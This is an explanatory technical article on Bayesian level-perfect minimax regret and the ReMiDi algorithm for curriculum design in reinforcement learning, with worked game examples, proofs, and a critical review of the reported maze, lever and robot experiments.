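Many policies can share the smallest possible worst-case regret, and minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them, so a student can stop learning while it still fails ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues propose Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), which chooses among these policies by solving the regret game in rounds. When the student and the teacher reach equilibrium, the procedure fixes the student's behaviour in every situation it can meet on the teacher's levels and removes those levels from the teacher's options. The two then play again on the remaining levels.

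### The refined game

The procedure describes a student's situation by its trajectory τ, the history of its observations and actions so far. Given a policy π and a set of levels Θ′, a trajectory is *realisable* if it can occur when the student follows π on some level in Θ′. The set of all such trajectories is T_π(Θ′). If π turns left or right with equal probability at the junction and Θ′ consists of the two T-mazes, T_π(Θ′) contains the walk up the corridor, the arrival at the junction and one turn in each direction. A trajectory from an ordinary maze belongs to the set only if exactly the same trajectory could occur in a T-maze.

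The *refined game* under π and Θ′ changes what both players may do:

- The student may play any policy π′ that agrees with π on T_π(Θ′). On all other trajectories it is free.
- The teacher may propose any level in Θ except those in Θ′.
- The teacher's payoff is still the student's regret, measured against the best return that any policy could get on the level.

In a finite task this game always has an equilibrium. The student's frozen choices can be treated as random events that neither player controls, so the minimax theorem applies as before.

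A BLP policy comes from playing such games one after another:

1. Find an equilibrium (π₁, Λ₁) of the ordinary regret game.
2. Freeze π₁ on every trajectory that can occur on a level in the support of Λ₁, and remove those levels from the teacher's choices.
3. Find an equilibrium (π₂, Λ₂) of the resulting refined game.
4. Freeze π₂ on the trajectories that can occur on any level removed so far or in the support of Λ₂, remove the new levels too, and continue until the teacher has none left.

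The last policy is the BLP policy. Each round removes at least one level, so the procedure ends, in the worst case after as many rounds as there are levels.

With the two T-mazes and the ordinary mazes, round one fixes the student's coin toss in the T-mazes. In round two, the teacher can propose only ordinary mazes, and the student can change what it does in them. Since one policy is optimal on all the ordinary mazes, the student's regret on them falls to zero. This rules out a student that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and fails everywhere else.

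The freeze can also affect levels that the teacher has yet to propose. Suppose an ordinary maze begins with the same corridor and junction as the T-mazes, but the episode continues after the turn and the goal is a short way to the left. The student still has to toss a coin at the junction and walk back if it turns right. If the detour takes 10 of the 250 permitted steps, it lowers the speed bonus by 0.036, so the student loses 0.018 on average. Round two cannot remove this regret, but the regret isn't specific to BLP, because every minimax-regret policy has to toss a coin at that junction.

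### What a new round cannot undo

Theorem 4.3 of Beukman and colleagues compares the student before and after one refined game. Let (π′, Λ′) be an equilibrium of the refined game under π and Θ′. On the removed levels, nothing changes:

Regret_θ(π′) = Regret_θ(π) for every θ in Θ′

On the remaining levels, the worst regret does not rise:

max over θ in Θ∖Θ′ of Regret_θ(π′) ≤ max over θ in Θ∖Θ′ of Regret_θ(π)

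The equality holds because π′ must copy π throughout any removed level. The student's first observation there is realisable under π, so π′ must act as π would. Whatever the student sees next is then also realisable under π, so the same constraint applies at every step until the episode ends. The two policies therefore have the same distribution over trajectories and the same return.

The inequality holds because the student may always keep its old policy. Since π is one of the strategies open to it in the refined game,

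max over θ in Θ∖Θ′ of Regret_θ(π′) = G(π′, Λ′) ≤ G(π, Λ′) ≤ max over θ in Θ∖Θ′ of Regret_θ(π)

This is the earlier three-line proof with the teacher confined to the remaining levels. It also holds for any other permitted policy in place of π, so π′ has the lowest worst-case regret on the remaining levels among all policies that satisfy the freeze. A policy that violates the freeze might have lower worst-case regret there.

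Theorem 4.4 follows by applying this result in every round. Let Θ_i be the levels removed before round i, and suppose that π_{i−1} is a minimax-regret policy, so its regret is at most R* on every level. The new policy π_i has the same regret as π_{i−1} on Θ_i, and its worst regret on the other levels is no higher than that of π_{i−1}. Its regret is therefore also at most R* on every level, so it is a minimax-regret policy. Since π₁ is a minimax-regret policy, so is every later policy. By the same theorem, the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next, and each removed level keeps the regret it had when the procedure removed it.

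These facts give a more detailed guarantee than a single ceiling. Write V_i for the worst regret on the remaining levels at the end of round i. Then

R* = V₁ ≥ V₂ ≥ V₃ ≥ …

and because a teacher at equilibrium proposes only levels with the highest regret available, every level removed in round i has a regret of exactly V_i, for good. A developer who could complete all the rounds would know the student's regret on each level.

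The inequality allows the worst-case regret to stay the same, although Beukman and colleagues describe it as improving monotonically. The theorem also allows regret to rise on one remaining level so that it can fall on another, as happens in their six-level game.

### The six levels, round by round

In the paired-observation version of the game, levels 1 and 2 look alike, as do levels 3 and 4, and levels 5 and 6. The table gives the rewards, along with the regrets each round allows.

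| Level | Reward for A | Reward for B | Regret after round one | Regret after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.057 to 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0.175 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.057 to 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In round one, the last pair of levels, 5 and 6, determines the minimax regret. These levels work like the two T-mazes, so the student has to toss a coin there and has a regret of 1 on both, while the teacher proposes each half the time. On the other two observations, the student can do anything that keeps its regret at or below 1. The table shows the ranges that plain minimax regret permits.

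Round two freezes the coin toss, and the teacher has to choose among levels 1 to 4. The student now has to bring each pair down to its lowest worst-case regret, the 0.175 calculated earlier. If it chooses A with probability a on the observation shared by levels 1 and 2, its regrets on the two levels are equal when

0.2a = 1.4(1 − a), so a = 0.875

Levels 3 and 4 are the mirror image, so there it chooses B with probability 0.875.

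The teacher also has to randomise. Within the first pair, it must propose level 1 seven times as often as level 2, so that the student gains nothing by favouring either action (7/8 × 0.2 = 1/8 × 1.4 = 0.175). The teacher's payoff doesn't depend on how it divides its proposals between the two pairs. If it uses both pairs, the procedure ends after round two. If it uses only one, a third round removes the other pair, but the student's behaviour doesn't change, because any other probability would have pushed one of the regrets above 0.175 in round two.

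Not every level benefits from round two. Suppose the student finishes round one choosing A with probability 0.286 on the first observation. Its regret is then only 0.057 on level 1 but the full 1 on level 2. Round two reduces the regret on level 2 to 0.175 but raises it to the same figure on level 1, where the average return falls from 0.043 to −0.075.

### What "Bayesian" does and does not promise

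A policy is *perfect Bayesian* if, after every trajectory, it acts optimally from then on under some belief about which level it is in, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Beukman and colleagues state in Theorem 4.6 that a BLP policy acts like a perfect Bayesian policy on every trajectory it can encounter on any level in Θ.

For a trajectory that first becomes possible in round i, the proof uses the teacher's Λ_i as the prior and updates it on what has happened so far. If another continuation did better under the updated belief, the student could switch to it from that point on and lower its expected regret against Λ_i. The refined game permits this switch because once a trajectory has left the frozen set, all its continuations are outside it too. But π_i is already a best response to Λ_i, so no better continuation exists. In situations the BLP policy never reaches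 on any level, the proof substitutes sensible behaviour, so the theorem does not cover what the student would do if a fault or a shove put it there.

The result rules out the stagnated student. Under every belief that fits the observations in an ordinary maze, solving the maze is better than failing, so a student that always fails is not acting optimally under any of those beliefs.

Theorem 4.6 gives a much weaker robustness guarantee, because a best response to the teacher's levels need not be minimax-regret. Given the observation shared by levels 1 and 2, the student assigns probability 7/8 to level 1, which makes A and B equally good. A perfect Bayesian student could therefore always choose B and have a regret of 1.4 on level 2. The limit on regret comes from Theorem 4.4, which Theorem 4.6 could not replace.

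The beliefs also don't come from a single prior. Under Λ₁, the levels of later rounds have zero probability, and Bayes' rule does not define a student's beliefs after a zero-probability event. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, note that the usual definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium leaves beliefs after such events unrestricted. BLP specifies them using Λ₂, Λ₃ and so on.

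### Why not minimise regret afresh at every step?

Beukman and colleagues show that two versions of a simpler alternative to the rounds fail. Both versions aim for good behaviour everywhere by requiring the student to be minimax-regret at every trajectory, considering only the levels that could have produced it.

One version keeps measuring regret from the start of the episode. Suppose two levels look the same at first and need different first actions, but the second observation reveals which level it is. Once the student sees that it is on level 1, minimax regret over the possible levels requires zero regret on level 1, so the student must already have taken the right first action for that level. The same reasoning for level 2 requires the other first action, so no policy meets both requirements.

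The other version measures regret from the current trajectory onwards, so the student's earlier choices no longer count. A policy can meet this requirement, but doing so can lose the overall guarantee. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the student is on level A or level B and lands in room A or room B. On either level, the room's letter matches the level's 99% of the time. The student must then bet $100 on which level it is on.

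| Policy | Regret on level A | Regret on level B |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on A | $0 | $200 |
| Always bet on B | $200 | $0 |
| Bet on the level that matches the room | $2 | $2 |
| Bet against the room | $198 | $198 |
| Toss a coin in both rooms | $100 | $100 |

Over the whole game, the minimax-regret policy is to bet with the room, which has a worst-case regret of $2. In room A, both levels are still possible and a wrong bet costs $200 on either, so a coin toss minimizes worst-case regret calculated from that point on. The same holds in room B. But a student that tosses a coin in both rooms has a worst-case regret of $100 over the whole game, fifty times the minimum.

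The advice is bad because it considers only which levels are possible and ignores the evidence about which is more likely. Room A is 99 times as likely on level A as on level B, so a student that began with equal beliefs would be 99% sure on entering room A that it was on level A. BLP keeps the $2 guarantee in this example. At equilibrium, the teacher must give each level a probability of at least 1%, since otherwise the student would do better to ignore the room. Both levels are therefore in the support of Λ₁, and round one fixes all the student's bets.

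Decision theorists know this problem from situations with a single person and no teacher. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe someone whose exam is in two days and may be hard or easy. The following values satisfy their conditions: a day of play is worth 10, and if the exam is hard, two days of study bring a bonus of 25 and no study brings a penalty of 15.

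| Plan | Exam hard | Exam easy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Play both days | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The minimax-regret plan is to play for a day and then study for a day. After the day of play, the option in the top row is no longer available. If she compares only the two remaining plans, studying has a worst-case regret of 10 and playing has one of 5, so she plays again, even though the exam hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new. If she keeps the top row in the comparison, studying still has a worst-case regret of 15 and playing has one of 20, so she studies as planned.

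Halpern and Leung prove that continuing to count forgone options prevents reversals as long as no information arrives. Reversals can still happen once she learns something. In their example, which uses a version of the rule that weights several possible beliefs, she initially plans to study. After the first day she finds out whether the exam is hard, and either way she then prefers to play.

BLP avoids all this by changing behaviour only on trajectories that could not have occurred in earlier rounds, so a choice that was part of the hedge in round one stays part of it.

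In the *perfect compromise equilibrium* of Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, players choose afresh at each decision and may hold several beliefs at once. They take the action that minimizes their largest loss under any of those beliefs, given what they and everyone else will do elsewhere. With a single belief, this becomes ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the betting game, a player who considers both levels possible but assigns them no probabilities would toss the coin in both rooms, because someone certain of either level would remain certain after seeing either room. Choosing afresh seems reasonable for firms or traders, who decide again at each stage and may not trust their own earlier plans. But a developer deploys a whole policy at once and can hold the student to it, so has little reason to give up the $2 guarantee.

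### Where BLP stops short of leximin regret

A more thorough way to break ties is to compare policies on their second-worst level, then their third-worst, and so on. This rule is called leximin when applied to returns. For regret, it means listing each policy's regrets from highest to lowest and preferring the policy with the lower number at the first place where the lists differ. It selects the same policy as BLP in the six-level game, but the two rules can disagree when levels share observations.

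Take three levels, a, b and c, that look identical, and three actions with these regrets:

| Level | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Equal mix of actions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For every action, the regrets on a and b add up to 2, so R* is 1. A student reaches this minimum if it plays actions 1 and 2 with the same probability p and action 3 the rest of the time. Its regret on c is then p, which can range from 0 to 0.5. The teacher proposes a and b half the time each, and never c.

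Leximin regret selects action 3 because its regrets are 1, 1 and 0, while those of the equal mix are 1, 1 and 0.5. BLP may select either. If round one ends at the equal mix, BLP freezes the student's entire policy, because there is only one observation. When the teacher proposes c in round two, the student can't respond, so its regret there stays at 0.5.

Action 3 is a better choice than the equal mix because it has less regret on c and no more on any other level. BLP still allows the mix, which is minimax-regret and is also perfect Bayesian under the belief that a and b are equally likely and c is impossible. BLP therefore narrows the choice among minimax-regret policies, but chance can still decide what happens on levels that look like the worst ones.

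Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that BLP breaks ties only by levels that the student can distinguish from the minimax-regret ones, and they name leximin regret as a direction for future work. They also suggest training on new levels while requiring that performance on the old ones not degrade. That would work here, since the student could move to action 3 in round two without raising its regret on a or b. But the student would have to check its performance on all the removed levels whenever its policy changed. Under BLP's freeze, it only has to determine whether the present trajectory could have occurred before, which is simpler but not always easy.

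### BLP among the refinements of Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can prescribe very poor play in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, trace a family of stricter definitions to this problem, and BLP addresses the same problem. Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the players to be in equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a game of its own. This helps little when players can't tell their positions apart, as *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) explains, and a student that sees five-by-five patches of a maze can rarely do so. Sequential equilibrium therefore adds beliefs. In the definition that *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) uses, every choice must be optimal under the player's beliefs at that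 point, and the beliefs must be consistent with how everyone plays. According to *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), every sequential equilibrium is also perfect Bayesian, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Sequential equilibrium would prevent the stagnation in the T-maze example, since no belief justifies failing an ordinary maze. In the six-level game, however, it adds no constraint beyond plain minimax regret. A student that believes level 1 is seven times as likely as level 2 is indifferent between A and B, so it may choose A with probability 0.286 and keep its regret of 1 on level 2. BLP is stricter because the teacher plays against the student on those levels in round two.

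Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* of 1978 comes closer. Both players occasionally make mistakes, but they make more harmful mistakes far less often than less harmful ones, and the equilibrium is the limit as the mistakes vanish. In the regret game, the teacher's least harmful mistake is to propose the level with the highest regret outside its support. If the student chooses A with probability below 0.875 on the first observation, level 2 has more regret than level 1, so almost all the teacher's mistakes on that pair are level 2, and the student should always choose A. Above 0.875, almost all the mistakes are level 1, and the student should always choose B. Only 0.875 is stable, which is BLP's answer. With the levels a, b and c, action 3 is better than the equal mix if the teacher proposes c even rarely, so a proper equilibrium selects action 3, as leximin does and BLP may not.

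*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists nine equilibrium refinements, including sequential and proper equilibrium, that are computable in polynomial time for games like the regret game. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, which has a branch for every level the teacher could propose, and PAIRED's mazes have more than 10^40 possible levels. The exact BLP procedure is no more practical at that scale. Its advantage is that each round is an ordinary regret game with some behaviour held fixed, so an existing training method can approximate the first few rounds, as Beukman and colleagues do with their algorithm, ReMiDi.

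## Does the refined method keep students learning?

Beukman and colleagues tested BLP with an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). In every task they tried, its students learned to handle ordinary levels much better than students of a standard regret-maximising teacher did. But they designed the tasks to cause stagnation, and their results do not show whether the students also kept their worst-case guarantee.

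### How ReMiDi works

As described, the algorithm closely follows the rounds of BLP. Each round starts with a new policy and a new teacher. The frozen policies choose the student's actions for as long as its trajectory could have occurred in an earlier round, and then the new policy takes over. If the whole trajectory could have occurred in an earlier round, neither the student nor the teacher learns from it.

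The refined method can use any kind of teacher. PAIRED, for instance, would need a new generator for each round but could use the same antagonist throughout. Beukman and colleagues used PLR⊥, which trains the student only on stored levels, for their neural-network experiments, and simplified the algorithm in several ways.

| Step | Algorithm on paper | Program they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Reaches equilibrium with the student | Replays high-regret levels from a buffer |
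| End of a round | Equilibrium | A fixed number of replays |
| Student | A new policy each round, combined with the frozen ones | One network throughout |
| Freezing | Earlier policies control earlier trajectories | No updates on parts of a trajectory that match an earlier level |
| End of training | No levels remain | Two or four rounds, the last of which runs until training ends |

To decide whether a new level matches an earlier one, the program repeats the student's actions in every level from the earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects the new level if a stored level matches it throughout. If the match ends partway, the new level can enter the buffer, but the student learns only from the part that differs.

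The refined method also keeps out duplicate levels, which can fill an ordinary replay buffer. Once the first buffer contains a T-maze, later buffers exclude every other T-maze that plays identically.

In the maze experiments, each of the first three rounds lasted 1,000 replays, and the whole run had 30,000 updates. The student therefore spent about a tenth of its training on the first three buffers and the rest on the fourth.

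### The six-level game

The simplest test used the six-level game in which pairs of levels share an observation. The student and teacher stored their action probabilities in tables, and the teacher's reward was the exact regret. Beukman and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times.

The standard teacher soon proposed only the two levels with the highest irreducible regret. (The paper's text lists these as levels 4 and 5, but the payoffs show they are 5 and 6.) Its student reached the minimax value of 1 but didn't reach the lowest possible regret on the other pairs. ReMiDi's first teacher also proposed only those two levels. Its second teacher then proposed the remaining levels, and the student reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret on every pair.

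This result agrees with the theory, but under nearly ideal conditions. Each observation has its own entry in the student's table, so learning about one pair of levels can't disturb what the student has learned about another, as it could in a neural network.

### T-mazes and blindfolds

In the first maze experiment, the random generator produced a T-maze half the time and an ordinary maze with 25 walls the other half. The teacher scored levels by their true regret, apart from sampling error in estimating the student's average return.

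Beukman and colleagues report that PLR⊥ trained "almost exclusively" on T-mazes, although these made up only half of the random levels. Its students did poorly on a standard set of unfamiliar mazes. ReMiDi proposed T-mazes at first and then stopped. Its students solved more of the test mazes than PLR⊥'s did, and they also did better than students of a teacher that minimised return. The comparison covered 10 training runs per method.

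In the second experiment, the generator replaced the student's observations with zeros in half the mazes. PLR⊥ again trained almost entirely on the irreducible levels, and ReMiDi again did better on the test mazes, where the student could see. But this time the PLR⊥ students solved many of the test mazes.

Beukman and colleagues point to earlier research on agents that learn to navigate blind. It may also have helped that blindfolded and ordinary mazes give the same rewards. Failing a short ordinary maze can therefore cause more regret than the blindfolded mazes do, in which case the teacher would present it again. In the T-maze experiment, by contrast, failing an ordinary maze can never cause a regret of 1.

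### Sixty-four levers

In the lever game, the student pulls one of 64 levers, and only one is correct. Half of the random levels show the student which one. On those levels, the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10.

| Levels | PLR⊥ success rate | ReMiDi success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | about 1/64 | about 1/64 |
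| Answer visible | close to chance | 100% |

PLR⊥ failed on the easy levels because it almost never trained on them. This result depends on rewards being ten times larger when the answer is hidden. A student that guesses at random has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden and 1.97 when it is visible. Without the tenfold increase, its regret would be 1.97 on both, and regret would not lead the teacher to favor the hidden levels.

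Beukman and colleagues conclude that both methods satisfy minimax regret, but the success rates don't establish this. If each lever is correct equally often, every policy succeeds on 1/64 of the hidden levels, even one that always pulls the first lever and so has a worst-case regret of 20 instead of the minimax value of 19.7. To check whether a student satisfies minimax regret, the researchers would have to examine how likely it is to pull each lever.

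### Four simulated robots

The last experiment used four simulated robots: an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker. On type A levels, the robot had to walk forward for 100 time steps while the level multiplied each of its actions by some factor. On type B levels, it had to guess whether the last number in its action should be positive or negative, and the episode then ended with a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The robot could see which type of level it was on.

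Beukman and colleagues measured how well the trained robots walked without any disturbance. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over 10 runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR⊥ | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Return-minimising teacher | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

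These are large differences. Both of the other teachers trained mainly on type B levels, where the robot learns nothing about walking.

Regret was only approximate here because nobody could calculate the best return on each type A level. Beukman and colleagues instead used the return of a robot trained without disturbances, reasoning that a policy that knew the disturbance could correct for it. This estimate is too high if a factor close to zero nearly disables a joint. The error could hardly have changed the teacher's choice between the two types, because a coin toss on type B has a regret of 10,000. But it could have made the teacher favour type A levels where the robot had little left to learn.

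The tests show that ReMiDi's robots learned to walk, but not how well they would cope with the worst disturbance, because the tests had no disturbances.

### How strong is this evidence?

In three of these tasks, the minimax guarantee required nothing at all on the ordinary levels:

| Task | Minimax value R* | Largest possible regret on ordinary levels |
|---|---|---|
| T-mazes and ordinary mazes | 1 | just under 1 |
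| Levers | 19.7 | 2 |
| Robots | 10,000 | probably a few hundred |

The experiments therefore show that one minimax-regret student can pull levers at random even when the answer is visible, while another chooses correctly whenever it is visible.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in tasks not designed to produce it. The rewards made irreducible regret about ten times as large as the rest in the lever game, and much larger still in the robot task.

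Tuning probably does not explain ReMiDi's advantage. The researchers tuned PLR⊥ on ordinary mazes and used the same settings for ReMiDi, apart from the buffers. In the robot tasks, they tuned PLR⊥ separately for each robot and again reused its settings for ReMiDi.

A more important gap is that neither comparison method trained on random levels. In the maze and lever tasks, half of the random levels were ordinary ones, so domain randomisation, or a version of PLR that mixes random levels into training, would have given students plenty of useful practice. Either might have done as well as ReMiDi with less computation.

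ReMiDi should have a clearer advantage when useful levels are as rare as mazes that require a key, because its second teacher could replay any it found. A test with T-mazes and rare key mazes would show whether this works.

### What does the method cost?

An exact BLP policy requires an equilibrium in every round, and there could be as many rounds as levels. Beukman and colleagues argue that the extra equilibria require little extra training in practice, because existing methods already run for a fixed number of steps and ReMiDi can divide those steps among a few rounds. They used four rounds in the mazes and two in the lever and robot tasks.

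Dividing the training steps among the rounds limits total compute but gives each round less time to approach equilibrium. In the exact algorithm, later rounds cannot correct a mistake made in an earlier one. For example, if the student turns left in the T-mazes with probability 0.6 when the first round ends, its worst-case regret stays at 1.2 however long training continues.

Freezing a level too early could be worse. If a round ends while the second buffer contains a solvable maze that the student has not yet mastered, later rounds must preserve behaviour that includes the student's failures on that maze. The program may partly avoid this because the student can still improve on frozen trajectories as its shared network learns from other levels.

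Beukman and colleagues suggest ending a round when average regret on the teacher's levels stops falling. That would be more sensible than ending it after a fixed number of steps, though regret also stops falling when a student gets stuck. To help training converge, they suggest more sophisticated algorithms, such as magnetic mirror descent, a method for two-player zero-sum games.

#### Recognising earlier trajectories

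ReMiDi also has to check whether a trajectory could have occurred on an earlier level. In the fourth round of the maze experiments, the program had to repeat the student's actions in up to 768 stored levels, 256 from each earlier buffer. This is manageable in a fast simulator, and the check is exact because the tasks are deterministic.

In a task with random outcomes, the same actions can produce different observations. Beukman and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to include the random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, in the level's description. This makes each level deterministic.

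However, this changes what regret means. Suppose a student earns 1 for correctly predicting a fair coin toss and loses 1 otherwise. No policy can average more than 0, so true regret is 0. If the seed becomes part of the level, heads and tails become separate levels, each with a best possible return of 1. The student can't tell them apart, so it has an irreducible regret of 1, as in the T-mazes. ReMiDi could remove these levels after the first round, but they would already have raised R*, and therefore the limit on regret in every other level.

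The other proposal is a learned belief model that estimates how likely each trajectory was under each earlier teacher. If the probability is below some threshold for all of them, the program treats the trajectory as new. But almost any long trajectory is improbable. With ten equally likely observations at each step, a particular 20-step sequence has a probability of 1 in 10^20. With a fixed threshold, the program would treat almost any long trajectory as new, so the developer would have to adjust the threshold for length.

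#### Forgetting

ReMiDi uses one network, so an update on an ordinary maze can change what the student does in a T-maze. Withholding updates on T-mazes does not prevent such a change and leaves it uncorrected. Beukman and colleagues therefore describe their program as only *approximately* maintaining performance on earlier levels.

The test scores would not reveal such forgetting. The maze tests contained no T-mazes or blindfolds, the robot tests measured only walking, and the success rate on hidden levers is the same for every policy. The six-level game experiment measured regret on the frozen levels, but its student had no shared network.

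Beukman and colleagues propose training periodically on the earlier buffers, which they considered for their experiments before choosing the simpler program. They also propose forbidding any loss of performance on old levels. Either change would make the frozen behaviour safer but would require more training on levels where the student can't improve.

### Could better regret estimates make stagnation more common?

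PAIRED shows why Beukman and colleagues expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve. Its antagonist can't tell the T-mazes apart either, so their measured regret is 0 and the generator isn't rewarded for proposing them. This inaccurate estimate protects the student from stagnating on T-mazes. If a developer replaced the antagonist with one that was given the goal's location, the measured regret would rise to its true value of 1, and the generator would start to propose T-mazes.

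Neither the older replay scores nor the MNA score of Mead and colleagues offers this protection. MNA averages nearly 0.5 in a T-maze for a student that turns left or right at random, but is 0 in an ordinary maze that the student has never solved. MNA may therefore be better at finding hard mazes without being any better at avoiding T-mazes.

More accurate regret estimates are simply an improvement when the student can see the whole level, as in the cheese and key tasks of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding rare, high-regret levels. In tasks with hidden information, the same ability would help a teacher find levels with irreducible regret.

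A developer who improves the regret estimate in such a task should therefore check which levels the teacher proposes. If the teacher keeps proposing the same kind of level and the student's return on those levels has stopped rising, it may be worth trying ReMiDi or mixing in some random levels.

### What have researchers done since?

As of October 2026, no replication or extension of BLP or ReMiDi seems to have been published, though one could exist. Later researchers have cited the stagnation problem but mostly tried other ways of choosing levels.

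Monette and colleagues, including Beukman, turned to learnability in 2025 and extended it beyond tasks with only success and failure by interpreting it as the variance of the student's success. Like the original score, the extended score can favour T-mazes. If a teacher scored levels by the plain variance of their returns, a T-maze would score 1 for a student that guesses at random, while an ordinary maze with a reward of 0.9 would score at most about 0.2.

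*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes PATH, a method with a more promising rule, although they did not design it for irreducible regret. PATH arranges levels so that each leads to slightly harder ones, for instance by adding an obstacle. In its first phase, it moves the student on when the student's average return reaches a target, and abandons a sequence of levels if the student misses the target too many times. A student in a T-maze would never reach a high target, so PATH would eventually drop the maze. But the second phase favours levels with high positive value loss, so T-mazes could return.

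Liu and Chen compared PATH with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark for simulated four-legged robots, also focuses on established methods, including PLR⊥, SFL and several versions of ACCEL and PAIRED. The evidence for ReMiDi therefore still comes almost entirely from tasks its inventors built for it.
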